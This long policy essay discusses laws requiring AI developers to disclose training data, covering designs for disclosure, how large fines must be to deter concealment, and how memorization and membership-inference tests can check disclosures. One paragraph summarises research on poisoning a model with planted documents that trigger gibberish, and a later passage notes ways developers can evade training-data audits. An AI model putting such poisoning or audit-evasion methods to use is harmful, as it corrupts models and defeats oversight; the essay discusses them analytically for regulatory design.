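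Some of the law's supporters reply that helping rivals is one of its benefits. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, calls transparency "a prerequisite for accountability, competition, and democratic oversight". This is a reasonable argument for revealing who controls important data. It is a weaker argument for revealing filtering methods, because a newcomer may have paid for the best ones and the largest companies could copy them fastest.

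Others point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their California disclosures without suing. Loring (2026), in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, infers that xAI must explain why its situation is different. But OpenAI's disclosure, according to Popular AI, groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, so OpenAI's example shows only that a vague disclosure does no harm.

xAI also argues that customers care how well a model performs, and that test results tell them more than a list of datasets. For comparing performance, this is right. But a test of a model's coding ability won't tell a company whether the developer paid for its data, or tell a parent whether the training set contained abusive images. A supporting brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups compares AB 2013's summary to an ingredient label.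 Shoppers taste the food to find out whether they like it, and read the label for things they can't taste. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes another supporting brief, adds that people need the information as citizens as well as consumers.

Security is a better reason than competition for developers to withhold some details. Someone who knows which websites a developer will copy next can plant text there to corrupt the model. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase, and that larger models needed no more documents than smaller ones. Knowing a developer's filtering rules would also help an attacker write text that gets past them.

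However, an attacker can already guess that developers copy popular websites, and a list published after training comes too late to help the attacker affect the finished model. The risk comes from sources the developer will use again. A law can deal with this by requiring developers to disclose past collection dates but not future schedules, and to send their rules for filtering dangerous material only to the regulator.

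### Five ways to disclose one fact

Northgate, the imaginary developer from the training data example, licensed 5% of the 12 trillion tokens used to train its Heron model from three publishers. The largest, Calder Press, supplied 0.36 trillion tokens, or 3% of the total. Northgate considers both the publisher's name and the percentage secret. The table shows how each design would treat this information.

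| Design | What the public reads | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Banded figures | "Calder Press: 2–4%" | The same, unless it asks for more |
| Confidential filing | Nothing | "Calder Press: 3%" |
| Redaction with stated reasons | "One book publisher: share withheld because rivals could copy our data mix" | The full entry, on request |
| Delayed publication | Nothing for 18 months, then "Calder Press: 3%" | "Calder Press: 3%" from the start |
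| Inspection on site | At most, that inspectors checked the entry | The contract and data records, at Northgate's office |

**Banded figures** take little work to produce and give authors the publisher names they need, but they hide only how much each publisher supplied. They also reveal more than intended if the developer publishes an exact total, so the total needs a band too. Suppose Northgate states that licensed text made up 5% of its data and puts the other two publishers in bands of 1–2% and 0.5–1%. A rival can subtract and conclude that Calder supplied between 2% and 3.5%.

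**Confidential filing** also protects the name and lets the regulator compare Northgate's figure with Calder's own records. But an author learns nothing unless the regulator is allowed to answer her questions. Oregon let drug makers claim trade secrecy freely and required the state to justify publication. By May 2020 they had made 4,865 claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. PhRMA put the total at over 10,500 by the end of 2023. As of the court's decision in August 2025, Oregon had never published any information claimed as a trade secret.

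A drafter can discourage blanket claims of trade secrecy by listing facts that never qualify, such as the languages in a dataset, and by making each claim lapse after two years unless the developer gives reasons for renewing it. The agency should also check a random sample of claims and be able to penalise baseless ones.

**Redaction with stated reasons**, which SB 53 uses for safety documents, tells readers that something is missing and why. An authors' society could see that Northgate had licensed books from an unnamed publisher and challenge the redaction. The challenge would achieve little unless someone independent could read the full entry and overrule Northgate, as in the *Dun & Bradstreet* procedure.

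**Delayed publication** suits information that loses value quickly. xAI released Grok-2, Grok-3 and Grok-4 within eleven months, so after a year and a half a rival would be reading about a mix its owner had probably abandoned. Authors could still use the information, since American copyright law generally allows three years to sue, but customers would get it too late to help them choose a model. If Northgate was still buying from Calder, Calder's name might stay valuable for longer than the percentage.

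**On-site inspection** reveals the least. In the copyright case *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs' lawyers could examine training data in a secure room on a computer with no internet connection. Inspectors could read Calder's contract in the same way, without taking a copy that someone might later steal from the agency. But each visit takes skilled staff, and the public has to trust their conclusion. Inspection makes more sense for the raw data and the filtering rules than for a single percentage.

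Calder's name and the 3% figure need different treatment. Northgate could publish the name when it releases Heron, but file the figure in confidence and publish it 18 months later. If the duty to name suppliers applied only to contracts signed after the law passed, Northgate and Calder would know about it when they agreed on a price, and Northgate would struggle to claim it had expected secrecy.

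## Set the size of the fine

A developer that doesn't want to disclose its training data can compare the cost of complying with the cost of getting caught. The economist Gary Becker based a theory of punishment on that comparison in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, and drafters can use it to work out a minimum size for the fine.

### The deterrence condition

Let G be what a developer gains by staying silent, for example the licence fees it avoids paying. Let F be the fine and p the probability that the developer ends up paying it. Silence brings in G for certain and costs p × F on average, so a fine deters only if

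**p × F > G**, or equivalently **F > G ÷ p**.

Suppose silence is worth €100 million to a developer and the regulator fines one silent developer in five, so p is 0.2. To deter silence, the fine must then exceed €500 million. The AI Act caps fines at 3% of turnover (a company's total yearly sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher, so only a developer with turnover above about €16.7 billion could be fined that much. A smaller developer would, on average, profit from silence even if the Commission fined everyone it caught the maximum.

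The formula assumes that a company cares only about the average outcome. A smaller fine will be enough to make executives comply if they dread a public scandal, but those who expect to leave before a regulator arrives may not comply at all.

It also assumes that honest developers are never fined. If a duty is vague, a developer that discloses in good faith may still face, say, a 5% chance of a fine. Disclosing then lowers its risk by 15 percentage points instead of 20, so the fine has to exceed €667 million to have the same deterrent effect. A clear form like the EU's template therefore reduces the fine a legislature needs.

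Better detection also reduces the fine needed to deter concealment. Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer of Heron, has turnover of €10 billion and faces a maximum fine of €300 million. With a one in five chance of being caught, it would pay €60 million on average, less than the €100 million it gains by withholding the information, so it doesn't disclose. A legislature could make disclosure the better choice by raising the cap to just over 5% of turnover, or by raising the chance of detection to just over one in three.

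Nobody yet knows the real p for AI. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information only on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Tips may help the office. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that the Commission has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on a model, and confidential reports from people who work with developers.

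American food labels are a discouraging precedent. Shen and colleagues report that 48% of the products the Food and Drug Administration sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

The probability p also depends on the kind of breach. Anyone can see when a developer has published no summary, so p could be close to 1 if the regulator is willing to act. A summary that leaves out one embarrassing dataset might have a p of 0.02, and deterring a €100 million gain would then take a €5 billion fine. A law should therefore punish concealment much more heavily than late publication.

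### Percentages and flat ceilings

The table applies a p of 0.2 to the main ceilings. For comparison, silence is worth 100 million in either currency.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, turnover of €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €300 million |
| AI Act, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €60 million |
| AI Act, turnover of €500 million or less | €15 million | €3 million |
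| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $200,000, then $600,000 |
| AB 2013 (California), through the state's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | $500 |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | 30 million won, about $20,000 | About $4,000 |

Better detection can't solve the problem under the flat ceilings, because a developer that gains $100 million and is certain to pay $1 million still comes out $99 million ahead. Low fines are easier to defend where the gain is small. A company saves very little by leaving an AI notice off its chatbot, so South Korea's fine may be enough to deter a small business, though it would barely affect a large one.

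A cap "per violation" also leaves a court to decide what counts as one violation. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, and Shen and colleagues expect California's attorney general to rely on the Unfair Competition Law. A developer that published nothing would owe at most $30,000 if a court counted each of AB 2013's twelve disclosure items as one violation, but up to $25 billion if it counted each of ten million Californian users. A drafter can remove this uncertainty by defining the unit, for instance as one violation per model per month.

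Private lawsuits under AB 2013 will add little pressure to disclose. A plaintiff must show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and can win only an order to comply or the return of what they lost. Shen and colleagues expect plaintiffs to sue over copyright or privacy instead.

A fine set as a share of turnover adjusts to the company's size, measured by sales, but not to what the company gained from the violation. The AI Act's 3% cap is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so a developer whose sales have since tripled faces a cap of 1% of its current sales. A developer that gives its model away and is funded by investors may have almost no turnover, so only the €15 million alternative would matter.

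A legislature could tie the ceiling to the gain. EU law on insider trading, for example, requires the maximum fine to be at least three times the offender's profit. A multiple deters only if it is larger than 1 ÷ p, so three times the gain is enough when regulators catch more than a third of offenders. If they catch a fifth (p = 0.2), the multiple must be more than five. The regulator would have to estimate the gain, and for unlicensed books it could start from what other developers paid for similar collections. The safest ceiling is probably a fixed sum, a share of turnover or a multiple of the gain, whichever is highest.

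### Daily penalties and false answers

Several American bills would fine developers by the day. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026), Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. An earlier Warner bill would instead set a minimum of $100,000 for each day an unregistered model stays available, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

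The bill's penalty of $250,000 a day can push a developer to publish quickly, even though a single violation would take 2,000 days, about five and a half years, to cost $500 million. A daily penalty works differently from a single fine because, once the regulator has found the breach, the developer is nearly certain to pay for each further day. If a developer gains $100 million by staying silent for three years, it gains about $91,000 a day, so a daily penalty of $250,000 makes it sensible to publish at once.

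If the penalty starts only when the regulator issues an order, Northgate can withhold its disclosures until the order arrives, publish them the next day and owe nothing. If the penalty runs from the first day of the breach, two undetected years would cost Northgate about $183 million. A law that starts the penalty at the order needs a separate fine for the period before it.

Regulators also need a penalty for developers that refuse to answer questions or give false answers. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same 3% ceiling on fines for these offences as for a missing summary. Wilson Sonsini warns developers that they can be fined solely for giving an inaccurate answer or for refusing to give the AI Office access to a model.

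Setting the same maximum fine for breaking a rule and for misleading the authority about it avoids a mistake in other EU laws. Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets three tiers of fines for most AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* puts the top tier, for prohibited practices, at 7% of turnover or €35 million. Most other breaches carry fines of up to 3% or €15 million, but misleading an authority carries at most 1% or €7.5 million. A company that has broken a rule in the 3% tier can therefore reduce the fine it should expect by lying about the breach, if the lie is likely to work.

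The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for misleading it during its review of the WhatsApp takeover, under a law that capped such fines at 1% of turnover. Facebook had paid about $19 billion for WhatsApp and kept it. A stricter bill in the US House of Representatives would make developers pay up to $1 million a day for material misrepresentations or for failing to comply with its audit rules, according to ArcaMax.

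### The €120 million fine on X

The closest precedent for a large transparency fine on an AI developer is the €120 million fine the European Commission imposed on the social network X on 5 December 2025. It was the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to open parts of their operations to users and researchers.

The largest part, €45 million, was for the blue checkmark. Twitter, now X, had given the mark to accounts whose identity it had confirmed. X sold it to subscribers, including anonymous ones, and still called them "verified". Fabbri (2026) notes in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each account. Users who wanted to know what the mark now meant had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a help page.

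X was fined another €35 million over its public archive of advertisements. Researchers could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time, and could not search by an advertisement's content or by who had paid for it. Each report took three minutes and 20 seconds, even if it was empty, because X had programmed the tool to wait through 100 two-second checks. Only 58% of a sample of advertisements shown to French users appeared in the archive.

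The remaining €40 million was for obstructing researchers' access to public posts. X approved none of their applications before 26 January 2024, and by that May it had rejected 95.8% of them. All three practices have equivalents in AI: a misleading label, a disclosure in a form nobody can use, and an access scheme that rejects nearly all applicants.

The European Commission had no guidelines for DSA fines, so it borrowed its method from competition cases. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025) considers each breach's nature, gravity and duration, and whether the company had offended before. The Commission rated X's checkmark "particularly serious" because it deceived users directly, and the other two breaches as at least serious because they hindered research and supervision. All three had lasted at least 27 months, on a platform with more than 94 million monthly users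 in the EU. X argued that the rules were vague and that it had acted in good faith. The Commission answered that a new law binds companies from the day it applies, but reduced the fine because the DSA was new.

The decision never turns these factors into a calculation. The Commission lists what X may have gained, including subscriptions, extra advertising and the fees it charged researchers, but doesn't estimate any of these gains or discuss the chance of getting caught. The fine works out at about €4.4 million for each month of the breach. If the three practices earned X more than that a month, the fine was too small to deter even a company certain to pay it, but the decision doesn't give enough information to tell.

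The Commission also had trouble calculating the maximum fine. DSA fines can reach 6% of turnover for each breach, and the Commission argued that this should include the turnover of every business Musk controls. X supplied a figure only for X Holdings, the company that directly owns the platform. The Commission could not find figures for the other businesses, so it kept the total fine for all breaches below 6% of X Holdings' turnover, which implies that X Holdings had sales of at least €2 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the sum lower than expected. A law can remove the incentive to withhold such figures by letting the regulator estimate turnover and placing the burden on the company to prove the estimate wrong.

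Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the fine was proportionate and added, "If you comply, you don't get a fine" (Jahangir, 2025, *Brussels Fines Musk’s X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*). The Commission had also investigated TikTok over its advertising archive, but TikTok avoided a fine by offering to improve the archive. The DSA lets a platform settle a case by making binding commitments (EU Law Analysis, 2025). Settling gets information published sooner, but it also lowers p for any company that plans to settle if caught.

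Musk and his companies filed three appeals on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The US government has since asked to intervene on his side, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the appeal by X.AI Holdings, the parent company, which shares liability for the fine with Musk personally. The company argues that the Commission gave inadequate reasons, used the wrong parameters and fined it for a period before it existed. The complaint about reasons has some force, because the decision explains little about the amounts. The outcome will matter for AI because the Commission may want to count a parent company's sales when it fines a developer.

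It is only partly clear whether X has complied. It now calls subscribers with the checkmark "premium" instead of "verified", according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the other two breaches, which promises better search tools and free data for eligible researchers. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that national regulators had judged the plan insufficient as a whole a month earlier. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so no one will know the result before early 2027.

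For a time, it was even unclear whether X had paid. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026), published on 19 March, reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the payment. Eleven days later, Alaphilippe (2026) complained in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission would not say whether X had paid or had only provided a financial guarantee, which EU law allows during an appeal. The Commission had not published its decision either. A US House committee released it in January, and the Commission published it in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). Other companies can't learn from a penalty if they can't read the reasons for it, so a disclosure law should require regulators to publish each decision promptly and to disclose whether the company has paid.

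Setting fines for AI developers will involve similar judgments. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Commission must take account of promises a developer made in a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine, but it can also increase it, which gives a developer some reason not to appeal automatically.

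### When honesty costs more than the fine

For training data, a large part of G is the cost of the lawsuits that disclosure may attract. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors, for example, was $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had ruled that June that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic's liability therefore came from where it got the books, which an accurate list of sources would reveal.

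The settlement was 1,500 times SB 53's ceiling for one violation, and a 3% cap reaches $1.5 billion only for a developer with turnover of $50 billion. But comparing the fine with the whole settlement overstates the benefit of silence, because the authors sued Anthropic even though no disclosure law had forced it to name its sources. The benefit depends on how much disclosure increases the risk. If publishing the sources raises the chance of a $1.5 billion loss from 10% to 40%, silence is worth 30% of $1.5 billion, or $450 million. At a p of 0.2, the fine must then exceed $2.25 billion, which a 3% cap allows only above $75 billion of turnover.

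Few developers are that large, so a legislature may do better to reduce G than to raise F. Barring plaintiffs from using a disclosure as evidence would reduce G very little, because an author who reads that Northgate used a pirate library can sue and obtain Northgate's own records through the court without citing the disclosure.

Full immunity for any source a developer discloses would give developers a much stronger incentive to disclose, but it would also let them use other people's work without paying. The novelist would learn that Northgate had copied her book from a pirate site, but the same disclosure would end her claim.

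A more promising safe harbour would limit what a developer owes if it discloses completely and on time. Suppose the law set a payment of $300 for each of the 500,000 books. A developer that disclosed them would pay $150 million. A developer that stayed silent would face a 10% chance of losing $1.5 billion, or $150 million on average, before any fine. Adding the risk of even a modest fine would therefore make disclosure cheaper on average.

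Authors would give up a small chance of $3,000 a book for a guaranteed $300. Some would object, reasonably, that the law had set a discount price for piracy. A legislature could partly answer this by offering the lower rate only for models already on the market, so that developers could not count on it for future models. The payment would also discourage developers from routinely declaring that any dataset may contain copyrighted books, because they would owe money for each book they named.

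The law can also reduce what developers gain by staying silent. One way is the TRAIN Act's presumption that a developer copied the work if it ignores a subpoena. Another is to pause the time limit for lawsuits while a developer hides a source that the law required it to name. Neither change takes anything from authors, and together with limited damages they would make honesty more profitable than silence at fines well below $2 billion.

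### Fines that are too high

Relying on an enormous fine to deter violations while spending little on enforcement works badly when the duty is unclear or the regulator makes mistakes. A developer that could lose €300 million over a miscounted list of web domains will spend heavily on lawyers, delay its release or declare everything it can think of, none of which gives readers better information.

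Article 101 limits the danger by requiring intent or negligence. A drafter can go further by giving developers 30 days to correct an honest mistake in a disclosure they filed on time. The grace period should not cover developers that filed nothing, since they could then wait for the regulator's letter before filing and still avoid a fine.

Under the AI Act, the higher of the cap's two figures applies even to small developers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. A start-up with €10 million in sales could in theory owe 18 months of turnover for a deficient summary. Article 99 applies the lower of the two figures to small companies, which would limit the same start-up's fine to €300,000, but Article 101 has no such rule. The requirement that fines be proportionate should prevent the worst outcome, though a drafter could simply extend the lower cap to small developers of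 general-purpose models.

A five-person company can also train on pirated books, and if its model is popular, it may gain far more than the lower cap of €300,000. A higher cap would not necessarily help, because a company can't pay more than it owns. For such companies, a regulator has to rely more on detecting violations and on non-financial sanctions.

### Whether fines change what companies do

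The best evidence that fines work comes from industries where regulators can measure the offence. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year. Most of the effect came from mills that were not fined but saw that the regulator was serious.

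Other research gives less support for using fines alone. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies of corporate crime and found the strongest effects where agencies combined several measures, such as inspections, advice and penalties. The evidence for any single measure was weaker and less consistent.

Paper mills had to measure and report their own discharges regularly, so a breach usually left a record. But a developer that omits a dataset may leave no trace outside its own files. The lesson about reputation probably applies to visible breaches, such as a missing summary, where one early fine could persuade many developers to publish. A fine is much less certain to change what developers hide.

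X's behaviour fits the idea that fines and other measures work together. It breached the rules for more than two years, through an investigation and a formal warning, and proposed changes only after the fine. But the Commission had also threatened daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, and *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) notes that X had 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark. Nobody can separate the effect of the fine from the effects of the deadline and the threat, and TikTok improved its archive without paying a fine.

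### Sanctions other than money

If the aim is to get information published, the most direct sanction is an order to publish it. A court can set a date and hold executives in contempt if they miss it. A regulator can also publicize the omission, for instance by requiring Northgate to state on Heron's download page that it has not disclosed its training data as the law requires. Business customers would see the notice before signing a contract.

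Fabbri argues that large platforms worry more about exposing how they work than about paying relatively small fines. His example is a Dutch case in which Meta gave the court no technical explanation for its interface design and later dropped its objections to changing it. His argument supports publication orders, but it also suggests companies will fight them harder than they fight fines.

Withdrawal from the market is the most powerful sanction in the AI Act. In serious cases the AI Office can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a quarter of Northgate's €10 billion turnover came from the EU, withdrawing all its models there would cost it almost €7 million a day, far more than any of the proposed daily penalties for a single violation. It would also cut off hospitals, schools and software companies that had built on Heron and done nothing wrong. Northgate may therefore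 reasonably doubt that the AI Office would order a withdrawal over a missing document.

The regulator could make a narrower, more believable threat to bar Northgate from releasing its next model until it has published an adequate summary for the current one. Existing customers would keep their service, but Northgate would fall further behind its competitors each week. The sanction works less well against a developer that releases weights for anyone to download, because no regulator can recall the copies.

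The most severe option is to make the developer delete its model. The US Federal Trade Commission has done this several times. In 2021, for example, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. Deletion takes away the benefit of misusing data, so it suits cases where the developer had no right to the data, but it is too harsh for a late or incomplete summary.

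Because models are opaque, it is hard to limit deletion to a single work. A developer can remove the novelist's book from its files in seconds, but it can't reliably remove what a trained model learned from it. Methods exist for making a model "unlearn" material, but Shen and colleagues point out that they don't guarantee what the model will produce afterwards. A court therefore has to choose between ordering the whole model deleted and leaving it intact. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy its pirated files but let it keep its models.

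Deletion can also destroy evidence. If Northgate erased Heron and its training data, other authors could no longer find out whether it had used their books, so a court that orders deletion should first place a sealed copy with an independent custodian. Newer Northgate models trained on text Heron generated would also remain. For most authors, though, the threat of deletion is more useful than deletion itself, because a developer that could lose a model worth billions has a strong reason to name its sources and pay for them.

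## Check whether a disclosure is true

A developer can publish its summary on time, fill in every field and still leave out the dataset most likely to get it sued. A fine deters such omissions only if someone can discover them. Examining the finished model is an unreliable way to do so, because a model can retain a text without reproducing it or produce a text that wasn't in its training data.

### What a finished model retains

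A model has memorised a passage if its weights hold the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the passage back out. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that some of what a model has memorised never comes out.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would have only a 0.5% chance of producing all 50.

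Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and the researchers recovered nearly all of the Harry Potter novel by prompting the model with the book's first few words. The model was trained on Books3, yet it memorised only some of the books. A novelist who cannot extract her book from a model has therefore learned very little about whether the developer used it.

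The opposite error also happens, because a model can complete a passage word for word without having been trained on an exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token passages that their models could complete word for word. They then deleted every exact copy from the training data and retrained the models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others were predictable patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model and found that many memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

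Long, distinctive passages are much better evidence. According to Cooper, the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a widely discussed paper, reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books, but Cooper criticises it for counting matches of only five words. Its prompts also included detailed summaries of each passage, so a model could have rebuilt short phrases from the summary.

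The paper could have checked for false alarms by running the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, which the models could not have memorised, but it did not. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, but wrote the critique because prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the headline figures. A court or regulator should ask for the false-alarm check before accepting any such figure.

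### Accuracy and completeness

A list of training data can include data the developer didn't use or omit data the developer did use. Shen and colleagues point out that omissions are much harder to find unless the checker already knows what to look for.

Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer of Heron, says it used a certain public dataset. A checker can take texts from that dataset and look for traces of them in the model. But to confirm that Northgate left nothing out, the checker would have to test every text Northgate could have obtained, including private collections unknown to outsiders. So regulators have to start with sources they already suspect, such as known pirate libraries and works named in complaints.

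Some disclosures can't be checked by examining the model. No test of Heron's answers can show whether people consented to the use of their messages or what Northgate paid its data workers. Shen and colleagues conclude that a law should not require disclosures that nobody can verify unless it also sets up a way to verify them.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It uses the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word. Models tend to predict texts from their training data better than other texts, but they also predict clichés well. One of the oldest tests, Zlib, therefore compares the model's predictions with how much ordinary compression software can shrink the text.

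In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 such tests on OLMo 2, a family of models whose complete training data is public, so they could check the results. They measured the chance that a test would score a random text used in training above a random unused one, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The best tests, including Zlib, reached only 0.68. When the researchers stopped matching the two groups of texts for quality, date and vocabulary, results moved by as much as 0.42, and a mismatch that raised one test's result could lower another's.

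More computing power doesn't fix this. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models on different selections of text to learn how predictions change when a text is left out. Their test still scored below 0.7 under normal training conditions. In one experiment, training a model twice on half the data raised the score from 0.62 to 0.744, so repeated texts are easier to detect.

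The better membership inference tests in Shi and colleagues' study averaged 0.86 on three sets of purpose-written maths problems, compared with 0.59 on everything else. One of the three sets comes from GSM8K, which developers use to measure their models' ability, so membership inference may help to check whether a developer trained on test questions.

An average score can also hide how often a test wrongly flags texts that weren't used in training. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should report how many used texts a test catches when it wrongly flags very few unused ones. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that, in one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, its test caught 12.42% of used texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unused ones.

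Suppose a regulator has a slightly weaker test, which catches 10% of the books a developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The regulator tests 10,000 books, of which the developer used 3,000. The table compares this with a case where the developer used only 100.

| | Developer used 3,000 | Developer used 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Used books flagged | 300 | 10 |
| Unused books flagged | 70 | 99 |
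| Used books missed | 2,700 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 9% |

In the first case, about one flag in five is false. The developer also used 28% of the 9,630 books without a flag, barely less than the 30% the regulator would have assumed before testing, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a book wasn't used. In the second case, the test is equally accurate, but most flags are false because the developer used so few books. A regulator that doesn't know how many books a developer used can't tell which case it is in.

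### Why nobody can establish the false-alarm rate

The example assumes that the regulator knows the 1% rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a regulator can't know this rate for a commercial model. To measure it for the novelist's book, someone would have to train Heron many times without the book and count how often the test flagged the book anyway. Outsiders don't have the data or the training method, and the repeated training would be too expensive even for Northgate.

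Researchers often use newer texts instead, because a model can't have trained on anything written after its cut-off date. But newer texts mention different events and may differ in style, so a test can detect those differences rather than whether the model trained on a text. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem, but it helps only authors who published around that date.

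Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flagged unused texts that resembled used ones. They described how a developer could discredit an auditor in court by demonstrating those errors. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, offer a method they say can guarantee a limit on the share of flags that are wrong. It would be useful for screening, but for a model like Heron the guarantee would probably still depend on finding comparable texts that Northgate certainly didn't use.

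Developers can also make the tests fail. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) trained a model on texts that other language models had reworded. This made the tests much weaker, although the model kept the underlying knowledge. Membership inference can help a regulator decide which developer to question, but it shouldn't be the basis for a fine.

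### Testing a whole collection

A weak test becomes more powerful when a regulator applies it to many texts from one source. Suppose the regulator suspects Northgate used a collection of 100,000 novels and tests 1,000 of them. At the rates above, it would expect about 100 flags if Northgate had used the collection and 10 if it hadn't. Chance alone would almost never produce such a gap. Testing a whole collection this way is called dataset inference.

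If a test for training data wrongly flags 10% of published novels, it will flag about 100 out of 1,000 even when the model was trained on none of them, so 100 flags would not show that a disclosure was false. One proposed solution is to compare each published work with unpublished drafts by the same author. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that authors rarely keep suitable drafts, and that even slight differences between the drafts and the published works can lead to false accusations. An author could also submit mismatched drafts on purpose. The paper suggests having an arbiter generate the comparison texts, but acknowledges that these may also differ from natural writing.

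Zhang and colleagues use an imaginary example to show a deeper flaw. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because it had been trained on reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about Harry. Publishing a book affects what other people write, and the developer may have trained on those texts. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book doesn't prove that it was trained on the book, though some authors have cited this ability in suing OpenAI.

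Newer methods work with less access. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes one that needs only a model's written answers. The tester trains the model a little further on the disputed texts and measures how much its answers change, since the change is larger for texts it has already seen. The developer must let customers train its model in this way, and the tester still needs comparison texts that the model hasn't seen. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports that its method resists evasion unless a developer uses less than half of the collection. Northgate could therefore escape detection by using 40,000 of the 100,000 novels.

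### Planted markers and traced outputs

An author or publisher can solve the false-alarm problem by preparing for it. Before publishing a web page, a newspaper picks one meaningless string at random from 1,000 and hides it in the page's code. Later it checks how well the model predicts each of the 1,000 strings. If the model never saw the published string, that string has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Zhang and colleagues show that if there are N possible strings and the newspaper treats any rank in the top k as evidence that the model saw the string, the false-alarm rate is at most k ÷ N. No one needs to retrain the model, because reviews and fan fiction wouldn't repeat a random hidden string.

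A watermark slightly favours certain randomly chosen words throughout a text. Training on watermarked text can be detectable even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. Watermarking suits a company publishing machine-written product descriptions better than a novelist, who would have to let software influence her choice of words.

Both methods work only for texts published after the owner adds the signal, and a developer's cleaning software may remove a hidden string. A marker also shows only that the model received the marked text, possibly from someone else's copy. Markers would be most useful to a publisher such as Calder Press, which could put a different one in each customer's files and see which copy leaked.

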